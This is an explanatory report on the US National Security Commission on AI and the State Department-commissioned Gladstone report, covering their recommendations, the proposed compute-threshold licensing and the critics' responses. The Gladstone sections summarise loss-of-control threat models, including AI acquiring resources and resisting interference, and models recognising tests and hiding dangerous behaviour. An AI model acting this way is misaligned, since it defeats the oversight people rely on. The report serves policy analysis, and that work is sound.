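### Sending Congress laws it could pass

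The AI commissioners released their first recommendations in March 2020 and planned to issue more every quarter, whereas most commissions save theirs for a final report. Levine (2020) explains in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* that they did this with the federal budget calendar and the speed of AI development in mind. The final report gives much the same reason and adds that officials wanted help while they were still deciding what to do.

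The commission also wrote draft legislation and executive orders. In a 2021 remark quoted by TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, Schmidt said the idea was to have "a hundred pages of legislation that they could just pass". The Cyberspace Solarium Commission worked in a similar way at the same time. A recommendation to "strengthen the AI workforce" requires someone in Congress to decide what that means, find the relevant statute and write an amendment. A draft provision lets a committee aide skip most of that work. It also gives the drafters more influence over the details, which makes their outside interests matter more.

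Proposals also had to reach Congress in time. The House and Senate each pass their own version of the NDAA, and then negotiators combine the two. The negotiators generally resist adding anything that neither version contains, so a proposal that arrives after both chambers have finished their texts usually has to wait for the next year's bill.

The commission proposed that the Pentagon add a classified technology annex to the National Defense Strategy, its main planning document. The annex would name the technologies that the armed forces needed for particular military problems and set out how to develop, buy and maintain them. The Pentagon would finish it by January 2021 and review it every year.

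The commission submitted the idea on 22 July 2020, as one of 35 recommendations. The House had passed its defense bill the day before, and the Senate passed its own the day after. A Democratic aide on the House Armed Services Committee told Defense Daily that the recommendations "came out too late to be included", but that the committee would look at them for the following year. The aide also said the commission's work was a top priority for Jim Langevin, who chaired the relevant subcommittee.

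The delay also left time for an argument about the idea of a classified annex. Davisson objected that the public has a right to know about any AI system that uses personal data, and that such systems "do not belong in a classified annex". Martijn Rasser, a former CIA analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, answered that publishing the plan would show adversaries how the United States intended to solve its military problems, and that congressional committees could still oversee it. Both could be right about different parts of the annex, because Davisson was talking about systems that collect information on people and Rasser about a plan for developing weapons.

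Some of the commission's advice was secret too, so public counts of its recommendations can't include it. Schmidt said "an analogous team that worked on the secret stuff" had a similar effect on federal spending.

### The final report

The commissioners approved their final report unanimously on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), which reprints their press release. The report has 756 pages, including 16 chapters of main recommendations and a set of "Blueprints for Action" that set out how departments should carry them out. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* summarised the report's message to the Pentagon as a warning to put AI into use quickly or risk losing the next major war.

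The commissioners asked for federal spending on AI research to rise to $32 billion a year by 2026. For comparison, the Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for civilian AI research in 2022. "If anything, this report underplays the investments America will need to make," they wrote. They also proposed several new institutions:

- a National Technology Foundation to support research on leading technologies
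- a digital corps of government technologists, modelled on the Army's Medical Corps
- a technology competitiveness council chaired by the vice president.

Other recommendations covered the government's own use of AI. Agencies would have to assess the risks of AI systems and update their privacy notices, an independent auditor would examine the systems, and an existing privacy oversight board would gain more power. EPIC approved of these measures, and Davisson considered the mandatory risk assessments among the most important reforms in the report.

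The commissioners declined to support a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Cipher Brief quotes their view that existing Pentagon procedures were enough to make such weapons safe, reliable and lawful. The Next Web (2021) quotes their condition that a human commander or operator must authorise the weapons' use. In a January 2021 draft, they said a treaty would be hard to enforce and against American interests, and preferred efforts to stop the weapons from spreading, according to The Independent's *AI weapon development is a ‘moral imperative’*. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* reports that they did not trust China and Russia to keep such an agreement.

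Campaigners for a ban thought this reasoning made the problem worse. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that a focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races". The disagreement is about whether China and Russia would build the weapons whatever the United States did. If they would, refusing to build them would leave the United States weaker. But if they are building them partly because they expect the United States to do so, the commission's advice would help bring about the race it was meant to win. In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, written just before the commission's report was published, Klare (2021) discusses the commissioners' warnings that military AI could cause conflicts to escalate. But he also describes the commission's purpose as getting AI into military operations rapidly, and a body with that purpose was unlikely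 to recommend a ban.

The commissioners also left it to others to propose legal limits on the American government's own use of AI, recommending that the president or Congress set up a task force to do so. Davisson said in Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* that this had been part of the commission's own job, and that the commissioners were passing it to "the next advisory body". His criticism was reasonable, because Congress had listed ethics among the nine subjects and the commissioners had drafted laws on many other subjects. But legal limits on government surveillance concern police and welfare agencies as much as the armed forces, and a commission on national security may not have been the best body to write them.

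Others were enthusiastic. Michèle Flournoy, a former undersecretary of defense, called the report "probably the most important commission report since the 9/11 Commission". At a House hearing on 12 March, Langevin praised its proposals for building and using AI ethically. Managers at Booz Allen and Deloitte, consulting firms that advise the government on AI, also welcomed it.

### Who counted the results

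The commission had eighteen months from its first recommendations to its closing date. The only exact figure for its effect on a particular law comes from Tara Rigler, its former spokesperson. She told the AI newsletter The Batch (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, 2021) that lawmakers put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the NDAA for 2021. These included testing recruits for computational thinking, funding AI research outside the military and training human resources staff to recruit AI specialists.

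In a press release, the co-chairs of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) counted 26 of their recommendations in the same law, compared with the AI commission's 19. FDD later counted 22 provisions. The difference does not prove that Solarium was more persuasive, because it had two advantages. It published its main report in March 2020, in time for that year's bill, when the AI commission was still a year from its final report. It also had serving legislators as members, which the AI commission did not. Without those advantages, 19 is a good result.

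Rigler did not say how many recommendations Congress could have adopted, so the 19 cannot be converted into a success rate. The July 2020 batch alone had 35. The 19 also differ in importance, since one may ask for a study and another for a new programme.

The Batch, citing an article in Wired, also reported that the commission's recommendations had entered "over 190 laws" in 2021. This cannot be right, because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws that year. The commission itself made a more modest claim in a September 2021 tweet, which Winters reproduces, saying that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills–some already law". Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills and pass very few, so the newsletter's figure probably refers to bills or to separate provisions.

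Schmidt said that the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion". That is difficult to check because many other people were trying to change the same bills. A legislator naming the source is better evidence. In 2021 Senator Michael Bennet said that his amendments to a large innovation bill drew on the commission's recommendations, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. But even with that bill, it is hard to say what counts as adoption. Congress never created the separate National Technology Foundation, and in a later version of the legislation it gave the existing National Science Foundation a technology directorate instead.

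Rigler also credited the commission with a new cyberspace bureau at the State Department, which the department approved in January 2021. That claim is weaker, because the department had told Congress in 2019 that it planned such a bureau, and Solarium had also asked for one. Government auditors then found that the department had not explained how the bureau would avoid interfering with another agency that had a similar job.

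The commissioners kept lobbying after the report came out. Bajraktari told Defense Daily that they would focus on getting specific proposals into the next NDAA. When Congress passed it in December 2021, Rasser wrote for CNAS (2021) that many of the commission's recommendations "are now law", though he gave no number.

Section 247 of that NDAA required the defense secretary to report to Congress every year on the commission's recommendations that concerned the Pentagon, according to *4 Key Takeaways from the Passage of the National Defense Authorization Act*, a post on SparkGov's company blog. This requirement may have been more valuable than the adoption of a few more recommendations, because it made the largest department keep responding to the commission's work after the commissioners had left. In 2022 the Senate's version of the next NDAA also included an extra $75 million to implement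 the commission's report.

### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The commission closed in October 2021, but much of its team kept working together. Schmidt, Work and Bajraktari set up the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private organisation that Winters calls a "privatized version" of the commission. The Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation paid for it. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, had suggested the model, according to AI Today. In the 1950s he had led a similar Rockefeller Brothers Fund project, which brought together business leaders, soldiers and academics to write reports on American policy.

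The move gave the team more freedom. It no longer had a closing date or a list of subjects from Congress, and as a private group it did not have to answer FOIA requests or open its meetings to the public. But it also lost the commission's official standing and became easier to criticise. When the project published a blog post that described protective AI regulation as "FOMO" and "virtue signaling", Winters, one of the commission's main critics, could attribute it to an organisation funded by an investor in AI.

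The project has since become part think tank, part campaign. It has six panels, on subjects from foreign policy to the armed forces. It also runs a large technology fair in Washington, visits universities to interest students in national security, and has helped create an AI course for managers in security agencies. By 2025 its staff were calling for a national programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans across a wide range of tasks. They compared the programme to the Apollo moon landings. The government had not commissioned this proposal, but some of the people behind it had first worked on the subject with public money.

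Congress has continued to ask Schmidt for advice. Before a House hearing in May 2023, he filled in a public disclosure form for witnesses, on which Schmidt (2023) listed himself as a director of the Special Competitive Studies Project and as a director, officer or adviser of several companies, including Rebellion Defense.

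## How the State Department came to commission the Gladstone report, and what it proposed

In October 2022, a year after the US commission on AI closed, an office in the State Department offered $250,000 for a study of the dangers of AI. Gladstone AI, a company of four people, won the money. Its report, *Defense in Depth* (2024), by Harris, Harris and Beall, proposed that the government license powerful AI models, forbid companies from training the largest ones, and consider making it a crime to publish some of the others.

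### The briefings

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded an AI company in 2016 and took it through Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley start-up program that Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, ran at the time. They told VentureBeat that they first had doubts in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2. GPT-3, a much larger version, convinced them a year later that AI would keep improving as companies built bigger models. They left their company and spent the next 12 months studying AI safety with researchers at the leading labs and briefing senior defense and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain. By late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, they were teaching courses on language models to American officials.

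According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, which broke the news of the report, officials at many of these early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said that another team or department was responsible for them. This is the brothers' own account, but it is plausible, because a model that might help someone design a pathogen, break into a computer network or escape its developers' control doesn't fall neatly within any one department's job. Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, confirmed that the briefings took place and that his department's leaders valued them, though he did so in a press release from Gladstone AI (2024), which was unlikely to include criticism.

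In late 2021 the brothers found a more receptive audience in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. The bureau works to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and some of its teams already coordinated with other agencies on dangerous new technologies. Jeremie Harris briefed the bureau with Mark Beall, who co-founded Gladstone with the brothers and was its first chief executive. Beall told VentureBeat for its article *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* that he had been head of AI policy at the Defense Department.

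Articles about the firm give its founding year as either 2021 or 2022, probably because the founders set up two related companies. In HigherGov's database of government awards, *Gladstone Ai Usa* gives 7 October 2021 as the founding date of one, and *Gladstone.Ai* gives 23 August 2022 for the other. The older company registered for federal contracts and assistance eight days after it was founded, which suggests that the founders hoped to work for the government from the start.

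### The tender and the award

On 26 October 2022 the bureau's Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund invited proposals for a "comprehensive assessment" of the proliferation and security risks of advanced AI, particularly while it is still in development. HigherGov's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022) reproduces the announcement. Applicants had to cover accidents as well as deliberate harm, and to include "misalignment", in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. US-based companies, universities and nonprofits could apply until 28 November. The fund expected to make one award of up to $250,000, a fortieth of the AI commission's original budget.

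OpenAI released ChatGPT two days after the deadline, so the bureau had asked for the study before most of the public or most of Washington was paying attention to the subject.

TIME dates the State Department's commission to November 2022, while Gladstone's website, as quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, gives October. Both dates fit the tender better than the award, since applications stayed open until almost the end of November. The award probably came on 11 January 2023, the date HigherGov gives for the older company's most recent federal award. The authors say they worked for 13 months, which matches the time from that date to February 2024, when they delivered the report.

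News coverage called the award a contract, but the announcement describes it as a cooperative agreement. Under federal law, an agency uses a contract to buy something for its own use, and a cooperative agreement to support work that serves a public purpose and in which the agency expects to be substantially involved. Bureau officials may have had more say in the study than an ordinary customer, although no public document shows how much they used it. The distinction also helps explain why the award is hard to find. Sweetspot, a directory of government contractors, lists three Air Force awards to Gladstone, worth well over $1 million, but none from the State Department. In most other respects, the arrangement resembled a contract for a report.

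### The decision behind it

TIME reports that the study was meant to help the bureau decide whether to add AI to the list of risks it monitors, a much narrower question than those the report addresses. The public announcement calls for an assessment and does not mention a plan for the whole government, though the full tender documents may have included one.

The State Department did not tell TIME what it decided, but its later spending gives some idea. On 1 April 2024, three weeks after Gladstone published its report, the same fund offered $2 million for work to protect AI developers against theft and leaks, according to HigherGov's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2024). In the call for proposals, which has the same title, the department warned that malicious actors could use stolen AI systems to improve weapons of mass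 destruction. In 2026 the fund offered another $4 million under the title *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*.

The office had evidently come to see AI as part of its work, but it's unclear how much Gladstone influenced that. Officials must have been preparing the April call while Gladstone was finishing the report, and they may have seen drafts. The officials also chose the part of the problem closest to their existing job. When a potential applicant asked whether the 2024 money was for aligning AI models or for securing them, the U.S. Department of State's *Response to Questions on NDF Funding Opportunity* said the fund mainly wanted "traditional cybersecurity".

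### Briefing officials and then bidding

Gladstone's founders had briefed the bureau on the dangers of advanced AI before the bureau paid Gladstone to assess them. The competition was open, but applicants had only 33 days to apply, and the public record does not show how many did. A company that had already explained the subject to the bureau had an advantage over any other applicant. The announcement used the word "misalignment", which few diplomats would have used in 2022. The word may have come from the briefings, although AI researchers had used it for years.

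None of this shows that anyone acted improperly. The person who tells an agency that it needs a study is often someone who could write it, and few people outside the AI labs had spent as much time on the subject as the Harrises. Federal purchasing rules restrict bidding by companies that wrote a contract's specifications, but there is no public evidence that Gladstone wrote any of this announcement. The more serious concern is that both sides leaned towards the same answer. The founders already believed that AI could become uncontrollable, and the officials would gain a new area of responsibility if Gladstone found that AI belonged on their list.

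Gladstone also had a financial interest, because it sells AI courses to government employees and the report recommends that the government spend heavily on teaching officials about AI. Eric Schmidt had a similar incentive on the AI commission, though he had invested in companies that might sell AI to the government, whereas Gladstone sells advice about AI's dangers. According to the company's press release, most of its revenue comes from government and it takes no money from venture capitalists or donors. That protects it from pressure by AI companies and philanthropists, but gives it a reason to recommend things that governments buy. Still, $250,000 is a small fee for more than a year's work by Washington consulting standards, and the report's most drastic proposals, such as a ban on some training, would not obviously make Gladstone any money.

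Beall left the company shortly before publication. On 11 March 2024, the day the report came out, he launched Americans for AI Safety, a political action committee that wanted Congress to pass AI safety legislation by the end of the year.

### Thirteen months of interviews

The authors spoke with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian government officials, staff at large cloud computing companies, specialists in security and AI safety, and, in the summary's words, "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI labs. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media in *Avoiding extinction* that they wanted to hear every important body of informed opinion. They interviewed executives, policy staff, researchers who work on making AI more powerful, researchers who work on safety, academics, AI auditors and skeptics about the risk.

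They also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction were asked to "red-team" the analysis and recommendations, or look for weaknesses as an opponent would. This was sensible, but it tested only some of the argument, because an expert on biological weapons can say whether an attack is realistic but is less likely to know whether a future AI model would resist being switched off.

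Gladstone delivered a 247-page report to the State Department on 26 February 2024. It then published a 13-page summary and sent the full text on request. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, obtained a 284-page copy and reviewed it section by section in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). He counted 161 pages without the appendices, acknowledgements and references.

### The argument for intervention

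Harris and colleagues were concerned with two kinds of catastrophe, a word they defined to include human extinction. The first is weaponization, in which people use AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, run disinformation campaigns or control swarms of robots. Harris and colleagues accepted that no existing system could fully carry out such attacks, but saw early signs of progress. Someone who stole a model from an American lab could use it against the United States without having to match the lab's research.

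The other is loss of control. The Gladstone report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can outperform people in every economically and strategically important area, and argues that companies do not know how to ensure that such a system will have the goals they intend. Whatever its goal, a system would be more likely to achieve it if it kept running, acquired resources and prevented people from interfering, so a sufficiently capable system might do these things without being malicious or being asked to. The report says that AI developed with current methods could "behave adversarially to human beings by default".

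The Gladstone report argues that competition makes both dangers worse. Each lab expects the first company to reach AGI to take most of the profits, so it has a strong incentive to build faster and little incentive to pay for safety measures that earn nothing. Some labs pay for these measures anyway, out of genuine concern, but a less careful rival may overtake a lab that slows down on its own. The report concludes that the government must impose the same limits on all of them.

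Mowshowitz agreed with most of this but thought the report had left out another way people could lose control. Even if AI works exactly as intended, people might hand it more and more decisions because they would otherwise lose out to competitors who did.

The Gladstone report also answers several objections. In response to the claim that regulation would weaken American companies, it argues that its rules would affect only a few developers, that some burden is unavoidable if companies are to stop taking dangerous risks, and that better security would help the United States by making its models harder for rivals to steal. It does not address what Mowshowitz considered the best objection, that governments often regulate badly and large companies learn to turn the rules to their advantage. This omission is significant because the plan depends on a new agency with broad discretion.

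### The plan

The plan has five parts, called "lines of effort". Those that need only presidential action come early, to gain time for slower work by Congress and foreign governments.

The Gladstone report proposed that, in the first one to three years, the president create an "AI Observatory" to follow the technology, a task force to coordinate agencies, and interim safety rules for developers. The government would also tighten export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI, especially chips. The report said that controlling the spread of this hardware might be the "most important requirement" for long-term safety. It suggested that the government explore granting export licenses only for chips with built-in technology that can reveal whether they are being used in a large training run. But it also warned that controls could backfire if they led other countries to build their own chip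 industries.

The president may not have had the power to impose the interim rules without Congress. The Gladstone report named four laws that might give him that power, including the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry, but acknowledged that the laws might not apply. In that case, it proposed asking companies to follow the rules voluntarily. Mowshowitz thought the large labs would refuse without much stronger evidence of danger.

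Meanwhile, the government would train officials, agree on warning signs of an AI emergency and write contingency plans for different scenarios. It would also pay for research on controlling advanced AI and develop safety standards. The Gladstone report acknowledged that testing has limits. Evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. A company can also manipulate tests of its own product, and a capable model might recognise a test and behave differently.

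After about four years, Congress would replace the interim rules with permanent ones. The main new institution, a Frontier AI Systems Administration, would write rules and license developers. Companies would have a legal duty to prevent harm from their models, and the most serious violations, such as defying an order to stop, would be crimes. In an emergency the agency could suspend licenses or halt AI development altogether, and companies could sue afterwards if the action was unjustified.

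The Gladstone report also said the government should "urgently" consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with prison as a possible penalty. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back. Edouard Harris told TIME that he and his co-authors had spent a long time looking for an alternative, because open-source software is "overall massively positive for the world". The report also discussed restrictions on publishing research that makes AI training more efficient, but acknowledged that these could harm the American industry and might be impossible to enforce.

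Finally, the United States would seek a treaty extending similar limits to other countries, an international agency to check compliance, and an arrangement with allies to control the supply chain. Mowshowitz pointed out that the Gladstone report did not explain why China would sign. If China did not, strict limits would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, unless the United States and its allies could cut off China's supply of advanced chips.

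### How the tiers would work

The licensing system would sort models mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Officials can estimate this number before a company starts training, but they can test a model's abilities only after it exists. The table lists the report's example thresholds, as Mowshowitz describes them, and shows where he places existing models.

| Tier | Operations used in training | Main consequence | Models in this range in early 2024 |
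|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ | Few restrictions | Small models |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Developer must test the model, which moves to Tier 3 if it scores 70% or more | Not given |
| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Developer must protect the weights from theft | GPT-3.5 |
| 4 | Above 10²⁵ | Too dangerous to train for now | GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, probably Claude 3 |

The test for Tier 2 models is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. It is meant to catch models that are unusually capable for the computation used. A company above a certain threshold would need the agency's permission both to train a model and to release it. A developer could also volunteer a smaller model for Tier 3, accepting stricter rules in exchange for protection from some legal liability. The agency could raise the thresholds as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower them if existing models proved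 dangerous.

Harris and colleagues based the thresholds on what they call the "AI breakout timeline", the time someone starting from scratch would need to train a model as good as the best available. Nuclear experts similarly use "breakout" for the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. The report's example aims for a breakout timeline of 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. The government would have that long to notice the attempt and respond.

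A simplified calculation shows how many chips this would allow. An outside estimate puts GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. For that to take 18 months, or about 47 million seconds, the would-be developer would have to be held to about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in early 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on paper and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the limit is about 1,100 chips. At that time, Meta alone was planning to have 350,000 H100s.

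The calculation also explains some of the plan's less popular proposals. If researchers published a method that cut the computation needed by two-thirds, the same 1,100 chips could train the model in six months instead of 18, which is why Gladstone AI considered controls on research. If a company published the weights of such a model, anyone could have it immediately, and the breakout timeline would be zero.

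Better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed threshold on computation. The Gladstone report acknowledged that limits on computation might eventually become "impractical" for this reason. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review added that the limits could speed this up, because companies legally barred from using more computation would work harder to make their algorithms efficient.

Mowshowitz thought the structure was sound but the thresholds were far too low. A leak of GPT-3.5, a Tier 3 model, would not have worried him much, and a ban above 10²⁵ operations would have covered models companies were already selling. The US government's existing rule, from a 2023 executive order, only required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶. He considered 10²⁷ the lowest realistic threshold for a ban, a hundred times the report's example.

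A co-author replied under the review that all the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". They were meant to show how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, and any specific figure would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but warned that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway. His concern was reasonable, because readers need some number to judge what the plan would cost, and the report offered only these. It is also unclear where the models of the time fell in the example. TIME wrote that the ban might begin just above the level of GPT-4 and Gemini, but the outside estimate for GPT-4 is about twice the 10²⁵ threshold. OpenAI had not published a figure, so the report may have used a lower one.

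Companies have since trained many models with more than 10²⁵ operations without causing a catastrophe on the scale the Gladstone report warned of. This suggests that the example was stricter than the models of 2024 required. It is weaker evidence against the plan as a whole, because the report sought a "wide margin of safety" against dangers it treated as uncertain and irreversible.

### How good the evidence is

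The summary's bibliography has 14 entries. Six are statements by AI companies or their leaders, including blog posts, testimony to Congress and a tweet. Five are news articles, two are sections of an earlier survey that Gladstone wrote for the same project, and one is a research paper. The full report has many more references, but most readers probably read only the summary.

The company statements are appropriate evidence for what companies say, and they show, for example, that OpenAI and Anthropic took the possibility of losing control of AI seriously. But the Gladstone report sometimes goes further than its sources. It says that all the leading labs had declared an "intent or expectation" of reaching human-level and superhuman AI by the end of the decade or sooner. In the headline of one of the articles it cites for this, the head of Google DeepMind says only that human-level AI could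 be "just a few years" away.

The 2019 research paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues supports the argument about loss of control. It proves mathematically that, in many simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals involves gaining power or keeping options open. The proof applies to ideal decision-makers that always choose the best strategy, and it does not establish that the models companies train will behave the same way.

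The summary cites Gladstone's own survey for the claim that poor security could let someone steal the most advanced AI systems. Mowshowitz agreed that security at the labs was inadequate, but found it strange that no theft of a major model's weights had been publicly reported. He guessed that nobody had yet tried very hard.

The report's most striking material came from unnamed lab employees. In *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), one of the report's authors called the employees' level of concern "difficult to overstate". In one account, a lab had tested new, poorly understood AI agents without monitoring or controlling them. Employees also passed on a joke at their lab about how much of its work ended up in China. Some estimated a 4% to 20% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with global and irreversible effects during 2024.

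No such catastrophe happened that year, but people who gave it a 4% chance, or even 20%, were not necessarily wrong. A larger problem is that nobody outside Gladstone knows how typical these employees were. Mowshowitz noted that the report quoted only three of about 200 people interviewed on the labs' lack of preparation for a loss of control. If the rest were satisfied, the three accounts would not be very alarming. He wanted to know what proportion of employees thought their own lab was unprepared, which the report could have given without identifying anyone.

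The authors' choice of contacts may also have affected the answers. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that conversations with friends at the labs had helped shape the founders' views before the study began. Friends of people who give briefings on AI risk may be more worried about it than their colleagues are. Edouard Harris said in the company's press release that the authors began with "some skepticism" about regulating the labs and that insiders persuaded them otherwise. That may well be true, but the authors already took the risk seriously and had been teaching officials about it since 2021.

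Gladstone had good reason to keep the names secret. Employees who criticised their companies could lose their jobs, and without anonymity Gladstone might have learned nothing about the lab that tested its agents without controls. Such accounts are useful leads for someone with the power to demand documents, such as a congressional committee, but they cannot show how common the problems were. Outsiders might be able to use FOIA to get the bureau's comments on drafts and any records it kept of the workshops, but not normally interview notes that Gladstone never gave to the government.

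## How officials, experts and AI companies received the Gladstone report

The State Department acknowledged the report but did not defend its proposals. In the week Gladstone published it, a department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the work as part of its constant effort to assess how AI fits its goal of protecting American interests. The official also stressed that the report did not represent the government's views, according to Egan in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. TIME had asked the department for comment several times and received none. The department does not appear to have said since whether the bureau added AI to the risks it monitors, the decision the study was meant to inform.

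The disclaimer on the first page is stronger than usual. Contractors normally write that their views do not "necessarily" reflect the sponsor's. Harris and colleagues left out "necessarily" and wrote that their views "do not reflect" those of the department or the government.

White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson responded by telling CNN that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the "most significant action any government in the world has taken" on AI, and that Biden would keep urging Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. This was an awkward answer because the order relied partly on a method that the Gladstone report distrusted, and Patterson's published remarks do not address that. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* explained that the order told a federal standards agency to write rigorous tests for AI systems. The Gladstone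 report warned that a company that knows the questions in advance can adjust its model to pass, and that teaching a model to hide dangerous behaviour is easier than removing it. It cited an expert with direct knowledge of one lab who believed the lab was already doing this.

In a 2025 comment on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, Edouard Harris recalled that before the report was released there was strong resistance "behind the scenes" to printing words like "extinction" and even "AGI". He did not say who resisted. Bureau officials are the obvious candidates, since their agreement with Gladstone gave them a say in the work, but outside reviewers could have objected too. The published summary's own text uses "extinction" only once, in a footnote. The full report contains the phrase "extinction-level threat", which most journalists quoted.

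### What the experts objected to

Greg Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training runs above a certain size. He was responding to a summary from TIME, and his objection was more about politics than the proposal's merits. The government used computation thresholds to decide which models needed extra reporting and oversight. Making a training run illegal was a much bigger step, and Allen did not expect it "absent some kind of exogenous shock". Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On the Gladstone Report* that Allen would probably have called a reporting threshold very unlikely a year or two earlier, and that there would be more shocks.

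Allen had some sympathy for the proposed ban on publishing model weights, because open models make the risks harder for policymakers to manage. But a US ban would not apply abroad. "Would that just mean that the open source community would move to Europe?" he asked. The same problem arises with China, whose companies now publish the best open models.

David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, liked the plan better than the reasons for it. He told Krietzberg that the report contained "a lot of hype" but also described real threats (*Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, TheStreet). He thought AGI was still a long way off and wanted more attention to biased algorithms, deepfakes and self-driving cars. He approved of securing the AI supply chain and thought the five lines of effort offered good ways forward, though he doubted any government could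 really control AI.

Bader's position is more consistent than it sounds. Better lab security and an office that follows the technology would be useful even if AGI never arrives. A ban on training the largest models is much harder to justify without the danger of losing control of AI, which was the part of the case with the least direct evidence.

The Gladstone report acknowledges that there is "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, according to Krietzberg, who read it in full. It adds that there is no evidence an AGI would behave safely either, and says its case relies on theoretical arguments guided by experiments with weaker systems. Many critics thought this was enough to dismiss the report. Others would say that nobody can have direct evidence about a machine that doesn't exist, and that the question is how much to spend on precautions in the meantime.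 The report also concedes, according to Egan, that regulation could "prove harmful" if AI developed more slowly than expected.

The critics had a stronger case against the survey. The report's estimates of a 4% to 20% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2024 came from so few people that a single answer could set the top of the range. Krietzberg found a post in which Harris said the authors had asked only "5-10" people, and that the 20% figure was somewhat anomalous, though people working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers.

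The question, about "global and irreversible effects", was also vague. Mowshowitz pointed out that the outcome of an election might have such effects. If the phrase meant something like a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage, he thought the low end of the estimates was reasonable. The Gladstone report had called the estimates informal and probably biased.

Another criticism concerned Harris himself. VentureBeat reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, had found an old LessWrong comment in which Harris called the "paperclip maximizer" a "very deep and interesting question". The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI that destroys everything else in pursuit of a trivial goal. Harris made the comment in a technical discussion of how to measure an artificial agent's power, and he suggested testing the idea in a small simulation. The comment confirms that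 he was thinking about uncontrollable AI before the State Department paid for an assessment of it, but he did not predict a catastrophe there.

People who already worried about AI were pleased with the report, though not all of them were convinced. Covarrubias (2024) read the summary, skimmed the rest, and wrote in *AI Safety Action Plan* that the report "looks pretty great". The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Its only comment came from a reader who had uploaded the full text so that others would not have to wait for Gladstone to email it.

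Mowshowitz's much longer review was more critical. He agreed that the danger was real but thought the report had failed to persuade anyone who knew the arguments and doubted them. He also expected its example thresholds to "gravely harm American competitiveness" and push AI development abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. One reader answered that a sensible threshold has to look too low at first, because algorithms will improve and regulators will rarely lower a limit they have set. Another predicted that chip makers, with billions of dollars at stake, would ask regulators to show them a model that was actually too dangerous to control.

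### The companies' silence

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond when TIME asked about their employees' complaints, and none of them seems to have published a reply later. They may have had little to gain from replying. They could not easily dismiss the subject because their own executives had warned about extinction, and endorsing the plan would have meant accepting a possible ban on their next models. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that many executives and staff at the leading labs wanted a more balanced approach and that important people there would welcome "common-sense safeguards". He may be right about safeguards in general, but his remark does not show that they would have welcomed the ones in the report.

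Meta had a particular reason to object. The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models* pointed out that a ban on publishing weights would have affected the company because it gave its models away. But the complaints came from smaller companies. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment on the report but directed VentureBeat to a social media post that he said summed up his view, apparently that the survey was unscientific. Someone had commented under the post that a Twitter poll would give more representative data.

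William Falcon, who runs the open-source AI development platform Lightning AI, wrote that "according to TIME" open-source AI would cause an extinction-level event. He called this a "very silly claim" and said closed models were more likely to do so. TIME had not reported that. Gladstone had written that advanced AI could, in the worst case, threaten human survival, and it wanted to restrict open weights because nobody can recall a model after its release. Falcon did not address that argument. DailyAI's *US-commissioned report says AI poses “extinction-level threat”* (2024) also criticized the proposed prison terms, suggesting that many readers would find them alarmist and heavy-handed.

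### "State Dept: AI poses 'extinction-level' threat"

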